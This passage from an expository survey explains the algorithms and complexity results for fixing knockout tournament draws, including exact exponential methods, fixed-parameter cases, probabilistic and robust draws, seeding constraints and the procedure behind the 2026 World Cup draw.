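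Evidence from elections also counts against relying on complexity to prevent manipulation. Under the single transferable vote, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places in each round, it is NP-hard for a voter to work out how to manipulate the result. Walsh reports that a simple program nevertheless found manipulations in a reasonable time for a wide range of elections, even with hundreds of candidates. In experiments with another rule, he did find hard cases, in which the votes were highly correlated and the election was evenly balanced, but adding a single independent voter made them easy. Mattei and Walsh raised the same doubt about knockouts in *Empirical Evaluation of Real World Tournaments* (2016). An organiser only has to find one winning draw for the players who have entered, which can be easy even if the general problem is hard.

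## Algorithms that find a winning bracket

Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm solves every case of the tournament fixing problem. But an organiser can solve it much faster than by trying every draw, and for some kinds of field she can solve it quickly.

The exact methods all start from the fact that each finalist has won half of the bracket. A favourite f can therefore win a group if the organiser can split it into two equal halves so that f can win one and somebody f beats can win the other. She first notes who wins each pair, then uses the pairs to find who can win each group of four, and so on up to the whole field.

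In the earlier four-player example, f beats x, x beats y, y beats f, and z loses to everybody. The pairs come out like this:

| Pair | Winner |
| --- | --- |
| f, x | f |
| f, y | y |
| f, z | f |
| x, y | x |
| x, z | x |
| y, z | y |

The four players can be split into pairs in three ways, and f wins the tournament only with {f, z} and {x, y}. In that bracket, f beats z, x beats y, and f then beats x in the final.

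The same recursion can count winning draws. For each split and each opponent f could beat in the final, the organiser multiplies the number of draws in which f wins one half by the number in which that opponent wins the other half. She then adds up the products.

### Getting down to 2^n

The recursion saves time because many draws share the same half or quarter, and the organiser needs to analyse each one only once. The time saved depends on how many results she can store.

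Aziz and colleagues give a version that uses almost no memory. There are at most 2^n ways to choose half of the field, then 2^(n/2) ways to choose half of that half, and so on. Multiplying these gives a running time of 2^(n + n/2 + n/4 + …), or roughly 4^n. A second version stores the results for every group of up to a quarter of the field, so only the first two splits count toward the product. This reduces the time to 2^(n + n/2), about 2.83^n, but the memory grows like 1.75^n.

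Kim and Williams reduced the time to about 2^n with *fast subset convolution*, a technique that Björklund, Husfeldt, Kaski and Koivisto published in 2007. The slow part of the recursion is going through every way to halve every group. The faster method ignores at first whether two halves fit together, and corrects for this afterwards. For a group S of k players, it works as follows:

1. Consider every set of k/2 players in S, and add up the draws in which f wins that set.
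2. Do the same for the draws in which somebody f beats wins the set.
3. Multiply the two totals. The product also counts pairs of sets that overlap.
4. Subtract every pair that fits inside a smaller group.

Two sets of k/2 players can cover all k members of S only if they don't overlap, so step 4 removes every overlapping combination. In the four-player example, f wins two pairs, {f, x} and {f, z}, and the players f beats also win two, {x, y} and {x, z}. The product is 4, but three of the four combinations share a player. Only {f, z} with {x, y} covers the field, so the answer is again one draw. The method is faster because a computer can build the totals in the first two steps for all groups together with about n × 2^n additions.

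This method also needs about 2^n units of memory. In 2018 Gupta, Roy, Saurabh and Zehavi achieved the same time with memory that grows only as a fixed power of n, as Liu and colleagues report. For 32 players, leaving out smaller factors, the methods compare like this:

| Method | Time | Memory | Steps for 32 players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trying every draw | n!/2^(n−1) | small | 1.2 × 10^26 |
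| Aziz and colleagues, low memory | 4^n | small | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| Aziz and colleagues, faster | 2.83^n | 1.75^n | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| Kim and Williams | 2^n | 2^n | 4.3 × 10^9 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 2^n | small | 4.3 × 10^9 |

A good computer should therefore be able to solve a bracket of 32, but it can't solve one of 128, the size of Wimbledon's, because 2^128 is about 3.4 × 10^38. For a field that large, the organiser needs the results to have some structure she can exploit.

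### Few types of player

A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* for some feature k of the input if an algorithm can solve it in f(k) × n^c steps, where n is the number of players, f is any function of k, and the exponent c doesn't depend on k. Increasing k then multiplies the running time by a factor that doesn't depend on n. A running time like n^k is much worse, even though it is polynomial for each fixed k. With k = 10 and 128 players, 2^k × n² is about 17 million, while n^k is about 10^21.

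Finding a winning bracket can be easier when the players fall into a few *types*. Two players have the same type if they get the same results against everybody outside that type. The organiser can then describe a group just by how many players of each type it contains. If 128 players form four types of 32, she has at most 33^4 (about 1.2 million) descriptions to consider, instead of 2^128 groups.

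Aziz and colleagues run the recursion in about n^(2k) steps when the players fall into k types. This is polynomial for any fixed k, but because k is in the exponent, it doesn't show that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable. The method suits a competition whose entrants fall into clear ability bands, such as professionals, semi-professionals and amateurs. It doesn't matter who wins within a band, but every professional has to beat every amateur, because a single exception creates new types.

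### Few upsets

If a ranking predicts every match, the top player wins under every draw and the organiser has no influence. Real rankings sometimes get matches wrong. In graph theory, a *feedback arc set* is a set of results whose reversal would make a perfect ranking possible, and the size of the smallest such set is the minimum number of results that would have to be reversed.

Aziz and colleagues showed that a field with b upsets has at most 4b + 3 types, because each upset adds at most four. Their method for types therefore runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of upsets, but with two upsets the bound on the exponent is already 22.

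Ramanujan and Szeider (2017), in *Rigging Nearly Acyclic Tournaments Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable*, removed the number of upsets from the exponent of n in the running time. With k upsets, only the favourite and the players involved in upsets, at most 2k + 1 in total, need to be treated individually. These players divide the rest of the ranking into at most 2k + 2 stretches, and everyone in a stretch has the same results against everyone outside it.

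The method then looks for the tree of victories, in which each player stands above the players they beat. It tries every possible skeleton, meaning the relative positions of the special players and the places where the branches between them meet. For each point in the skeleton, it also tries every possible size of the group below. Each size is a power of two, so a field of 128 allows only eight sizes. This keeps the number of combinations within a function of k times a fixed power of n.

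The remaining packing problem is to choose how many players from each stretch go into each part of the tree, so that every part has the right size and nobody in it outranks the player at its head. Players within a stretch are interchangeable, so the problem has only about k² whole-number unknowns, and a standard algorithm solves such problems quickly when there are few unknowns. The total time is k^(ck²) times a fixed power of n, for some constant c.

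In 2018 Gupta, Roy, Saurabh and Zehavi replaced the packing step with a greedy rule, described in Suksompong's survey, for filling the rest of the tree. This cut the first factor to k^(ck). If we ignore the constants, the factor for ten upsets falls from 10^100 to 10^10. A year later, Gupta, Saurabh, Sridharan and Zehavi showed how to turn any tournament into a logic puzzle whose size depends on the number of upsets but not on the number of players. This reverses the translation in the hardness proof, which turns puzzles into tournaments.

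The requirement that there be few upsets is hard to meet in a large field. Among 128 players there are 8,128 possible matches, so a ranking that gets 95% of them right still leaves about 400 upsets. The requirement suits small fields, or sports where the better player almost never loses.

### Few unpredictable players

One player may be involved in many upsets. Suppose a newcomer enters a field of 127 perfectly ranked players, beats the top 63 and loses to the other 64. Restoring a perfect ranking by reversing results would take 63 reversals, but removing the newcomer is enough. The smallest set of players whose removal leaves a perfect ranking is a *feedback vertex set*. It is never larger than the smallest set of upsets, because removing one player from each upset also leaves a perfect ranking.

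*Tournament Fixing Parameterized by Feedback Vertex Set Number Is FPT* (Zehavi, 2023) showed that the problem is also fixed-parameter tractable in k, the number of unpredictable players, which answered a question posed in several earlier papers. The algorithm first finds these k players, which takes about 3^k times a fixed power of n steps. It then tries every skeleton for them and the favourite, much as the method for upsets does.

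The new part of the algorithm is how it places the ordinary players. It goes through them from strongest to weakest and adds each one to the tree below players it has already placed. Any ordinary player above the new one in the tree is therefore stronger and certain to beat them. The algorithm has to check actual results only where an ordinary player is directly above or below a special player, so it can record how many places it has filled in each part of the tree without recording who filled them. The running time is again k^(ck) times a fixed power of n, the same form as the best bound for upsets, so the newer result includes the older one.

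Zehavi's examples are tennis and chess, where most matches are predictable and the surprises come mainly from a few young players who have not yet shown how good they are. This seems a more realistic assumption than a small total number of upsets. But the bound doesn't specify the constant c, and Zehavi left an implementation and a test on real data to future work, so the bound doesn't show how many such players an organiser's computer could handle.

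### A favourite who beats few players

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is either the number of players the favourite beats or the number who beat the favourite.

For a favourite f who beats ℓ players, the proof is short. A champion needs log₂ n wins, so if ℓ is smaller than that, f can't win and the organiser can stop. Otherwise n is at most 2^ℓ, and the 2^n method takes about 2^(2^ℓ) steps multiplied by a fixed power of n, which is the form the definition requires.

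An algorithm can meet this definition and still be slow. If the favourite beats seven players in a field of 128, the bound is 2^128, the same as before. Wang and colleagues also show that little improvement is possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. In the hard tournaments from the NP-hardness proof, the favourite beats exactly log₂ n players, so n = 2^ℓ. A method that took only 2^(2^(ℓ/c)) steps, with c greater than 1, would solve those tournaments in 2^(n^(1/c)) steps, which the hypothesis rules out. The first check is the part useful to a real organiser, because it can make a search unnecessary.

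### A favourite who loses to few players

In the other case, suppose k players beat f. As before, call them rivals, and call the players f beats helpers. If the field has no more than k × 2^k players, the 2^n method is already fast enough to meet the definition. In a larger field, the algorithm relies on the kind of schedule mentioned earlier, in which at least one rival is eliminated in every round until none are left.

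Such a schedule exists whenever f can win, because the organiser can convert any winning draw into one. She finds the last round in which rivals are present but none loses. The losers in that round are all helpers, and she moves them into a half of their own, where they play one another. The round's original winners form the other half and play their later matches one round earlier, so f wins that half as before. In the final f meets the winner of the helpers' half. Repeating this change produces the required schedule.

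All k rivals can therefore be eliminated within k rounds. Each player left after those rounds has won a small bracket of 2^k players. Wang and colleagues define a *winning-witness forest* as a collection of k such brackets that contains all the rivals and in which f or a helper wins each bracket. If such a forest exists, the organiser can arrange everyone else as she likes, because the other small brackets contain no rivals. Only f and helpers then survive the first k rounds, so f wins every remaining match.

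If only one player, b, beats the favourite, the small brackets have two players, so in a field of at least four the favourite can win if and only if somebody beats b. Aziz and colleagues mention that in January 2014 Nikolay Davydenko was the only man in tennis's top 64 with a winning record against Rafael Nadal. If those records decided every match, an organiser who wanted Nadal to win would only need to draw Davydenko in the first round against a player who beats him.

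With two rivals, the brackets have four players. This explains why f can't win in the earlier example, where f beats everyone except b and c. Only b beats c and only a beats b, so a would have to win a small bracket containing both b and c. That takes two victories, but a beats only b, so there is no forest, however many helpers the field contains.

For larger k, the algorithm finds a forest by *colour coding*. It gives each rival a unique colour and colours everyone else at random from the remaining k × 2^k − k colours. It then looks for a forest in which no colour appears twice. This is much quicker than trying every set of k × 2^k players, which would put k back into the exponent of n, because the algorithm only has to track which colours it has used. A random colouring may give two members of the only forest the same colour, so the algorithm repeats the process until it is unlikely to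 have missed a forest. There is also a version without randomness.

The total time is about (2e)^t times a fixed power of n, where t = k × 2^k − k and k is the number of rivals. The factor (2e)^t is about 26,000 for two rivals, 3 × 10^15 for three and 10^44 for four. With four rivals and 128 players, even the ordinary 2^n method has a better bound. The guarantee is therefore useful for a dominant favourite with one or two rivals, and mostly theoretical beyond that.

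### Where the easy cases end

A favourite who belongs to no cycle of victories can win only if nobody beats them. This suggested that the problem might also be easy when the favourite is *nearly* free of cycles. Liu and colleagues studied four ways to measure this:

- the fewest results one must delete so that no cycle passes through the favourite
- the fewest other players one must remove to achieve the same
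- the fewest results one must delete so that no cycle passes through any rival
- the fewest results one must delete so that no cycle passes through any helper.

The problem is easy when any of these numbers is zero, but NP-hard when any of them is one. Unless P = NP, this rules out fixed-parameter tractability and even a running time like n^k, where k is any one of these numbers.

Every cycle through f starts with a win over a helper and returns through a rival, so it must include a helper beating a rival. In the earlier hard cases where f beats almost three quarters of the field, a helper beats a rival in only one match. Deleting that result breaks every cycle through f, and every cycle through a helper too if the helpers have a perfect ranking, but it leaves the hard tournament among the rivals intact. For the measure based on rivals, Liu and colleagues instead ranked the rivals perfectly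 and put the hard tournament among the helpers.

An organiser therefore gains little from knowing that her favourite is involved in few surprises, because the difficulty may come from matches between other players. The problem becomes tractable again if the measures for helpers and rivals are *both* small. Every cycle contains a helper or a rival, so deleting a few results leaves a perfect ranking of the whole field, and Zehavi's algorithm applies.

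The problem stays NP-complete even when the helpers and the rivals each have a perfect ranking and only the results between the two groups are irregular. An earlier version of the work left this case open. To settle it, Liu and colleagues first showed that the players in the tournament from the original hardness proof fall into two groups, red and blue, each with a perfect ranking. They then placed this tournament in a larger one with a new favourite who beats the red players and loses to the blue ones. The extra players extend both rankings, and the new favourite can win only if the old one wins a bracket of exactly the original players.

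Suppose a cup brings together two leagues. Within each league the higher-ranked player always wins, but results between the leagues are irregular. Finding a winning draw is still NP-hard in general. If the helpers and the rivals each have such a ranking, the organiser can use Zehavi's algorithm when deleting k results, for some small k, would break every cycle through her favourite. Removing the players in those matches, at most 2k of them, leaves everyone else in a single ranking.

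## Choosing a bracket when match results are uncertain

Every search method so far starts from a list of who would beat whom, but an organiser seldom has one. At best she has estimates from past results or betting odds, so she looks for the draw that gives her favourite the best chance of winning. She works with a table of the probability P(i, j) that player i beats player j, for every pair of players, instead of a tournament graph.

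### A player's chance of taking the title

To win a bracket, a player must win one half of it and then beat whoever comes out of the other half. Vu, Altman and Shoham, in *On the Agenda Control Problem for Knockout Tournaments*, turn this into a recursion. If f is in half A, then

chance that f wins the bracket = (chance that f wins A) × Σ (chance that i wins B) × P(f, i),

where the sum runs over every player i in the other half, B. The same formula gives the chances within A and within B, and so on down to single players. It assumes that match results are independent. Two given players can meet at only one point in a bracket, so the number of steps grows only with the number of pairs.

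Suppose the favourite F faces a weak player W, a middling player M and a strong player S. F beats W with probability 0.9, M with 0.5 and S with 0.2. M beats S with probability 0.5 and W with 0.7, and S beats W with 0.9. The three draws give F very different chances:

| First-round matches | F reaches the final | F wins the final, once there | F takes the title |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F–W and M–S | 90% | 35% | 31.5% |
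| F–M and S–W | 50% | 27% | 13.5% |
| F–S and M–W | 20% | 62% | 12.4% |

When F starts against W, M and S are equally likely to reach the final, so F would win the final, if F reaches it, with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. Starting against S leads to the easiest final, but F seldom reaches it. A random draw would give F a 19% chance of winning the tournament, and the organiser can raise this to 31.5% by choosing the bracket where F starts against W.

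If she may use any tree, she can let M play S, the winner play W, and the winner of that match play F. F's chance of winning is then 44.5%. This fits the earlier rule that a favourite does best by playing only the final. A favourite who has to beat both i and j succeeds with probability P(f, i) × P(f, j). If i and j play each other first, the favourite has to beat only the winner, and the chance is a weighted average of P(f, i) and P(f, j). That average is at least as large as the smaller of the two probabilities, which is at least as large as their product. The rule does not determine how to arrange the other players.

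### Which versions are hard

Vu and colleagues examined how the difficulty depends on the trees the organiser may use and on the kinds of probability in the table. With the later proof for certain results added, the picture looks like this:

| Match results | Any tree | Balanced bracket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All certain | Easy | NP-complete |
| Certain or a coin toss | Easy if the favourite must be sure to win | NP-complete |
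| Any probabilities | Open in 2009 | NP-complete |
| Almost consistent with a strength order | Open in 2009 | NP-complete |
| Fully consistent with a strength order | Open in 2009 | Still open in 2021 |

In the easy case with coin tosses, the organiser ignores the toss-up matches and looks for chains of certain wins from the favourite to every other player. If these exist, she can combine them into a tree in which the favourite is sure to win.

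For balanced brackets, the proof with coin tosses starts from the vertex cover problem. Suppose a city wants to post guards on k street corners so that every street has a guard on at least one end. The tournament has a player for each corner and a player for each street. The favourite can beat corner players but not street players, and a corner player beats the players for the streets that end there. Additional players face the street players in the early rounds, while the corner players are reduced to k, plus a spare who can't beat any street player. The favourite is sure to win only if those k can eliminate all the street players.

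Matches between two street players are coin tosses. If no remaining corner player can beat a particular street player, the organiser can't rely on another street player to eliminate them, because that player might win the toss. The proof depends on these coin tosses, because the organiser could arrange such eliminations if the results were certain.

If the number of players isn't a power of two, the organiser may give one player a bye in any round with an odd number of players. With 2^m + 1 players, she could give her favourite a bye in every round before the final, but finding the best arrangement is still NP-hard. The problem is also NP-complete when match results are known in advance and the organiser can choose the shape of the tree, but each player has to enter in a prescribed round.

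Real players usually have some order of strength. The probabilities are fully consistent with such an order if the stronger player in each pair has at least an even chance, and every player does at least as well against a weaker opponent as against a stronger one. No order meets these conditions in the four-player example. M and F are evenly matched, but M does better against S than F does, which implies that M is stronger, while W beats M 30% of the time and F only 10%, which implies that F is stronger.

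Vu and colleagues proved the problem NP-hard if the second condition may fail by any small amount ε. In the hard cases they built, however, the favourite is the strongest player and beats everyone with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is 1% and there are 128 players, any draw gives the favourite at least a 93% chance, and the hard part is determining whether some draw gives 100%. The proof therefore doesn't show that it is hard to find a good draw for a strong player.

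In 2009, nobody knew whether a fast method exists when the order is fully consistent. Suksompong still listed the question as open in 2021, although the version in which the organiser can also bribe players was by then known to be NP-hard. Nobody seems to have published an answer since.

### Random upsets that the organiser can see

In a different kind of model, chance decides the result of every possible match before the draw, and the organiser sees all the results. In the *Condorcet random model*, also called the Braverman–Mossel model, the players have a ranking, and the weaker player in each pair wins with probability p, independently of other pairs. Researchers have asked how large p must be before every player is likely to have a draw that they would win.

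If the weakest of n players has probability p of beating each opponent, they would beat p × (n − 1) opponents on average, and they need to beat log₂ n to win a knockout tournament. For that average to reach log₂ n, p must be at least about log₂ n / n, which is 5.5% for 128 players, 1% for 1,024 and 0.002% for a million. If p is far below this, the weakest player almost certainly beats too few opponents to win under any draw.

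Proving that upset rates near this level are enough is harder. Vassilevska Williams first proved that every player is likely to be a superking, and so to have a winning draw, when p is a large enough multiple of √(log n / n). To be a superking, the weakest player typically needs at least log₂ n players who lose to the weakest player and beat the strongest. Any given player does both with probability p², because both results are upsets, so p² × n has to be at least log₂ n. For 8,192 players, this requires an upset rate of about 4%, while the weakest player needs a rate of only 0.16% to expect enough wins.

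Stanton and Vassilevska Williams, in *Manipulating Single-Elimination Tournaments in the Braverman-Mossel Model*, showed that the organiser can manage with fewer upsets. If the upset probability p is a large enough multiple of log n / n, she can probably pair each player in the weaker half of the field with a different player in the stronger half whom they beat. This follows from Erdős and Rényi's 1964 theorem on random pairings. The first round then eliminates the whole stronger half. The organiser repeats this until her favourite is the strongest player left, and therefore very likely to be a superking.

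Every extra round of this kind requires a higher upset rate, because fewer players remain. Doubling the rate halves the share of players without a guarantee. In a field of about a million, the proof covers the top half of the players at an upset rate of 0.17%, the top three quarters at 0.34%, and the top seven eighths at 0.68%.

Kim and colleagues then showed that a large enough multiple of log n / n works for *every* player. Since the weakest player can't win with less, log n / n is the threshold, up to a constant factor. In their proof, the weakest player is likely to beat someone in the top sixth of the ranking, and the organiser chooses a bracket in which that opponent reaches the final and loses to the weakest player.

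A single ranking with a single upset rate leaves out a familiar feature of sport, the weak team that often beats one particular strong team. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2021), in *Generalized Kings and Single-Elimination Winners in Random Tournaments*, let every pair have its own probability, anywhere between p and 1 − p, and don't assume any ranking. They proved that the threshold is the same. If p is at least 100 ln n / n, where ln is the natural logarithm, then in a large field every player x is likely to have a winning draw, which the organiser can find quickly:

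1. At least 6% of the players can each expect to beat about 45% of the field or more. Player x probably beats more than log₂ n of these strong players, and the organiser picks log₂ n of them.
2. She makes each one the head of a group, with group sizes 1, 2, 4 and so on up to n/2.
3. She fills all but the three largest groups with players their heads beat, so these heads are sure to win their groups.
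4. In the three largest groups, she includes enough players whom the head beats to make the head very likely a superking within the group.
5. Player x then beats the heads one by one, from the smallest group to the largest.

The proof shows how the necessary upset rate falls as the field grows, but it doesn't apply to tournaments of ordinary size. With 1,024 players, 100 ln n / n is more than one half, and p can't be that high. The theorem first applies at 2,048 players, with an upset rate of 37%. Simulations suggest that much lower rates have similar effects. Manurangsi and Suksompong guarantee that 90% of players are kings when p is at least 50 ln n / n, but simulated fields of 100 players reached 90% at about 3 ln n / n, an upset rate of 14%.

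The organiser gets this power from seeing the upsets before she makes the draw. Suppose 128 players enter, each match has a probability p = 10% of an upset, and she knows the ranking but not the individual results. The weakest player has a 10% chance against any opponent, so their chance of winning the seven matches needed to take the tournament is one in ten million under every possible draw. If she can see the results, there are on average nearly 13 opponents the same player would beat, and the player needs to face only seven.

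### What errors in the estimates can cost

An organiser who relies on estimated probabilities also has to allow for errors in them. *Robust Draws in Balanced Knockout Tournaments* (Chatterjee, Ibsen-Jensen and Tkadlec, 2016) measures how far the favourite's chance of winning the tournament can fall if every probability may be wrong by up to ε. A draw is *robust* if the fall is small.

If each estimate in the four-player example may be off by up to five percentage points, F has at least a 24.2% chance of winning the tournament when starting against W. Even if every error is in F's favour, that chance is at most 19.5% when starting against M and 17.3% when starting against S. The organiser can therefore be confident that starting F against W is the best choice, although she can't be confident that it gives F the estimated 31.5% chance.

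Larger brackets can be far more fragile, even if the organiser believes that every result is certain. Chatterjee and colleagues start with 32 players lined up by the spawning process from the NP-hardness proof. The favourite f can win a bracket of these players under only one draw, and a single unexpected result makes f lose. They then add 32 newcomers, who lose to f but beat the other 31 original players. The organiser now has at least two ways to make f win:

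- She can put the newcomers in one half and the original players in the other. Player f wins the original half and then beats a newcomer in the final. All 31 matches in f's half have to go as planned, and so does the final.
- She can swap f with one newcomer, z. Player f now beats newcomers on the way to the final, while z beats the other original players. Only the five wins that take f to the final, the five that take z there and the final itself matter.

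If the table is right, f is certain to win either way. If the original favourites of the individual matches are a little less certain to win than she thinks, the two draws differ greatly:

| Possible error in each probability | f's guaranteed chance among the original players | f's guaranteed chance after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percentage point | below 73% | above 89% |
| 5 percentage points | below 23% | above 56% |
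| 10 percentage points | below 8% | above 31% |

With n players, small errors can cause a loss of about (n/2)ε under the fragile draw and at most (2 log₂ n − 1)ε after the swap. For 1,024 players, the multipliers are 512 and 19.

Suppose the organiser predicts every result with certainty. A match is *crucial* if an upset in it alone would make her favourite lose. If each match's win probability may be off by a small amount ε, the favourite's chance of winning can fall by about ε times the number of crucial matches. She can count these quickly by reversing each match in turn and replaying only the matches above it in the bracket. When results are uncertain, she instead adds up how strongly the favourite's chance depends on each match. In the draw that starts F against W, this total is 1.52, so errors of one percentage point can lower F's chance by about 1.5 points.

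Checking the robustness of a given draw is easy, but finding a robust winning draw is NP-complete because finding any winning draw is. In a field with few types of player or few upsets, the organiser can list all winning draws in a compact form and find the most robust one, at least approximately, in polynomial time.

The draw with the highest estimated chance isn't always the safest. In another example with 64 players, the favourite always beats 31 weak players, beats each of 16 "medium" players 40% of the time, and beats each of 16 "big" players 60% of the time. Big players have a 51% chance against medium ones, and both always beat the weak players. The organiser puts the weak players in the favourite's half and wants a big player to win the other half. Her best draw pairs big players with medium ones in the first round, so that the big players' slight advantage can count in several rounds.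 This gives the favourite a chance of just over 50.6% of winning the tournament, compared with 50.2% if she keeps the two groups apart until the semi-final.

An error of two percentage points could turn the big players' advantage into a disadvantage, which would also count repeatedly. The favourite's guaranteed chance of winning is below 42.9% with the mixed draw and above 43.2% with the groups apart. The differences are tiny, so the example shows only that an organiser may have to choose between a draw with a higher estimated chance and one with a higher guaranteed chance.

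### A few uncertain matches

An organiser may be sure of all but a few match results. *On Controlling Knockout Tournaments Without Perfect Information* (Blažej, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gave the first fixed-parameter algorithm for this situation. If the results of u pairs are uncertain, there are 2^u possible combinations of results, and each gives a complete tournament graph with a known probability. The favourite's chance of winning under a given draw is the total probability of the graphs in which the favourite wins with that draw.

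Take the earlier four-player field, in which f beats x, x beats y, y beats f, and z loses to everybody. Suppose x now beats y only 70% of the time. If x beats y, f wins under the draw that pairs f with z and x with y. If y beats x, y beats everyone, so f can't win under any draw. The best possible chance for f is therefore 70%.

In general, an organiser who wants the favourite to have at least a 70% chance of winning considers every collection of graphs with a total probability of 70% or more. For each collection, she checks whether a single draw makes the favourite win in all its graphs. Blažej and colleagues' algorithm does this by treating the favourite and the players involved in upsets or uncertain matches individually. It follows the paths from these players' leaves to the top of the bracket. Away from those paths, the same player wins each match in every graph, so the algorithm needs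 separate records for each graph only along the paths. It then fits in the remaining players much as Ramanujan and Szeider's method does.

The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k, the number of uncertain pairs plus the number of upsets among the certain results, but the computation is still enormous. Five uncertain pairs produce 32 graphs and more than four billion collections, and when k is three, the bound on the number of possible records has 245 digits. An organiser who wants her favourite to be certain of winning needs to check only one collection, the one that contains every graph. A draw that passes this check also protects her against players who might fix the uncertain matches among themselves, because her favourite wins whatever they do.

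Blažej and colleagues suggest replacing the number of upsets with the number of unpredictable players, as Zehavi did for the case where match results are certain, but they leave this to future work.

So far the organiser has made the whole draw in advance. *Robust Value Maximization in Challenge the Champ Tournaments with Probabilistic Outcomes* (Bhaskar, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) shows how much she can gain by deciding as results come in. It studies a ladder, the sporting version of the amendment procedure, in which challengers enter one at a time to face the current champion. The organiser wants to guarantee popular players as many wins as possible. If she must fix the order beforehand, no fast method can always find an order that achieves even a fixed fraction of the best possible guarantee, unless P = NP.

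If the organizer can choose each challenger after seeing the previous result, a fast method guarantees at least half the highest possible number of wins by popular players. She first sends the popular champion all the unpopular players the champion is sure to beat. She then sends an unpopular player whom a waiting popular player is sure to beat. If the champion wins, that adds another popular win. If the champion loses, the organizer sends in the waiting player, who beats the new champion, so only one match is lost for each popular champion who is beaten.

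## Seeding rules, and tests on real match records

So far the organiser has been free to put any player on any leaf of the bracket. Most large competitions don't allow this, because spectators would object if the two best players met in the first round.

The strictest rule in common use places everyone by rank. This *standard order* starts with the final, 1 against 2, and repeatedly doubles the field. Each doubling gives every player a new neighbour, so that the two ranks add up to one more than the size of the new field. The order is 1, 4, 2, 3 for four players and 1, 8, 4, 5, 2, 7, 3, 6 for eight. If the higher-ranked player wins every match, the top four reach the semi-finals and the top two reach the final. A given ranking produces only one draw, so a dishonest organiser could change the draw only by tampering with the ranking.

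In a men's tennis tour event with 32 players, according to *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds*, eight players are seeds. The top two can't meet before the final, the top four can't meet before the semi-finals, and none of the eight can meet before the quarter-finals. About one in 1,050 possible draws satisfies these conditions, which leaves about 10^23 draws. The World Snooker Championship also has 32 players, but its rules fix the positions of all 16 seeds relative to one another. The organiser can choose only which unseeded player each seed meets first, which leaves 16!, or about 2 × 10^13, draws.

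The four Grand Slam tennis tournaments have 128 players and 32 seeds. At the 2026 Australian Open, the top two men, Carlos Alcaraz and Jannik Sinner, could meet only in the final. The rules also restrict where lower seeds are placed. For example, seeds 9 to 12 must be in different eighths of the draw from seeds 1 to 4.

Such rules restrain an organiser only if she can't choose who the seeds are. Wimbledon used to adjust the men's seeding for results on grass over the previous two years, and in rare cases a committee could change the women's seeding. Since 2021 the seeding has followed the world rankings alone, according to *How do Wimbledon seedings work?*, a guide from the LTA, Britain's tennis federation. Organisers still have some discretion over who enters, because each Grand Slam awards its wildcards, which are places in the draw, as it sees fit (Australian Open, *How Grand Slam tournament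 draws are made*).

American college basketball leaves much more to judgement. The NCAA, which runs the championship, gives the task to a committee of 12 officials from colleges and conferences, the leagues in which the colleges play. They choose 44 teams to join the 32 that qualify by winning their conference tournaments. They then rank all 76 by repeated secret ballots and place them in the bracket. The members consult many statistics, but the NCAA says no single metric determines their decisions. They can also depart from the ranking when placing teams. They try to balance the regions of the bracket and, where possible, to keep teams from the same conference apart in the early rounds. In the opening round, they may also change a pairing to avoid a regular-season rematch or for geographic reasons.

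### The 2026 World Cup draw

The 2026 men's football World Cup had 48 teams, which first played in 12 groups of four. Each group's winner entered a predetermined quarter of the knockout bracket, so the group draw also partly seeded the bracket.

FIFA (2025), football's world governing body, sorted the teams into four pots, mainly by world ranking, and each group received one team from each pot. Spain and Argentina, ranked first and second, had to go into opposite halves of the bracket, and so did France and England, ranked third and fourth. All four had to be in different quarters, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described as a "tennis-style" bracket. FIFA assigned the hosts Mexico, Canada and the United States to groups A, B and D respectively. Each group had to have one or two of the 16 European teams and could have at most one team from any other continental confederation.

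Csató, Becker and colleagues (2026) found by simulation, in *On the non-uniformity of the 2026 FIFA World Cup draw*, that only about one in a million random allocations satisfies all these rules. FIFA therefore drew the teams one at a time and put each in the alphabetically first group that still allowed a valid draw to be completed.

This procedure doesn't make every valid allocation equally likely. Suppose the first pot contains teams 1, 2 and 3, the second contains teams 4, 5 and 6, and teams 2 and 5 can't share a group. There are four valid ways to pair the teams, and two of them put team 1 with team 5, so a draw that gave all four the same chance would produce that pairing half the time. But if team 1 is already in Group A, it gets the first team drawn from the second pot, so its chance of meeting team 5 is only one in three.

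The actual draw had similar effects. The lowest pot included the winners of four European play-offs, who were likely to be much stronger than the other teams in it. In a uniform draw, each host would have had about a 67% chance of meeting one of them. Under FIFA's procedure, the chance was 77% for Mexico, 72% for Canada and 69% for the United States, purely because of their group letters.

The order in which FIFA emptied the pots also mattered. Csató and colleagues compared all 24 possible orders, and FIFA's had the smallest average error, 0.64 percentage points per pair of teams. With the order 4, 2, 1, 3, Paraguay would have had about a 39% chance of sharing a group with the winner of one intercontinental play-off, compared with 18% in a uniform draw. An organiser who sets the procedure can therefore shift the odds considerably, even if she draws every ball honestly.

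### Which players can still win

Some of the guarantees for unseeded brackets fail as soon as there are two seeds. In the earlier four-player example, f is a king who beats half the field, which is enough to guarantee a winning draw without seeds. But f can win only by meeting z, who loses to everybody, in the first round. If f and z are the two seeds, they can't meet before the final, so f has no winning draw.

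In *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds*, Manurangsi and Suksompong proved that when there are two seeds, a king who is one of them always has a winning draw if he or she beats at least n/2 + 1 players, one more than the result without seeds requires. Their method is close to the original one for kings, but it sometimes has to pair the other seed with a particular kind of opponent in the first round. Whoever beats a seed inherits the restrictions on that seed's place in the bracket, so the organiser can use the first round to move those restrictions to a player for whom they do no harm.

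An unseeded king may have no winning draw even if they can beat everyone except one player, z. Suppose only y can beat z, and y and z are the top two seeds. They can't meet before the final, so z always reaches it. The king would then have to beat z to win, and can't.

With four or more seeds, even a king among the top two can be in this position. Suppose the favourite f and another player z are the top two seeds, and y is the third. Player f beats everyone except z, while y beats only z. The rules keep y and z apart in the first round, so y loses to somebody else, and nobody left can beat z.

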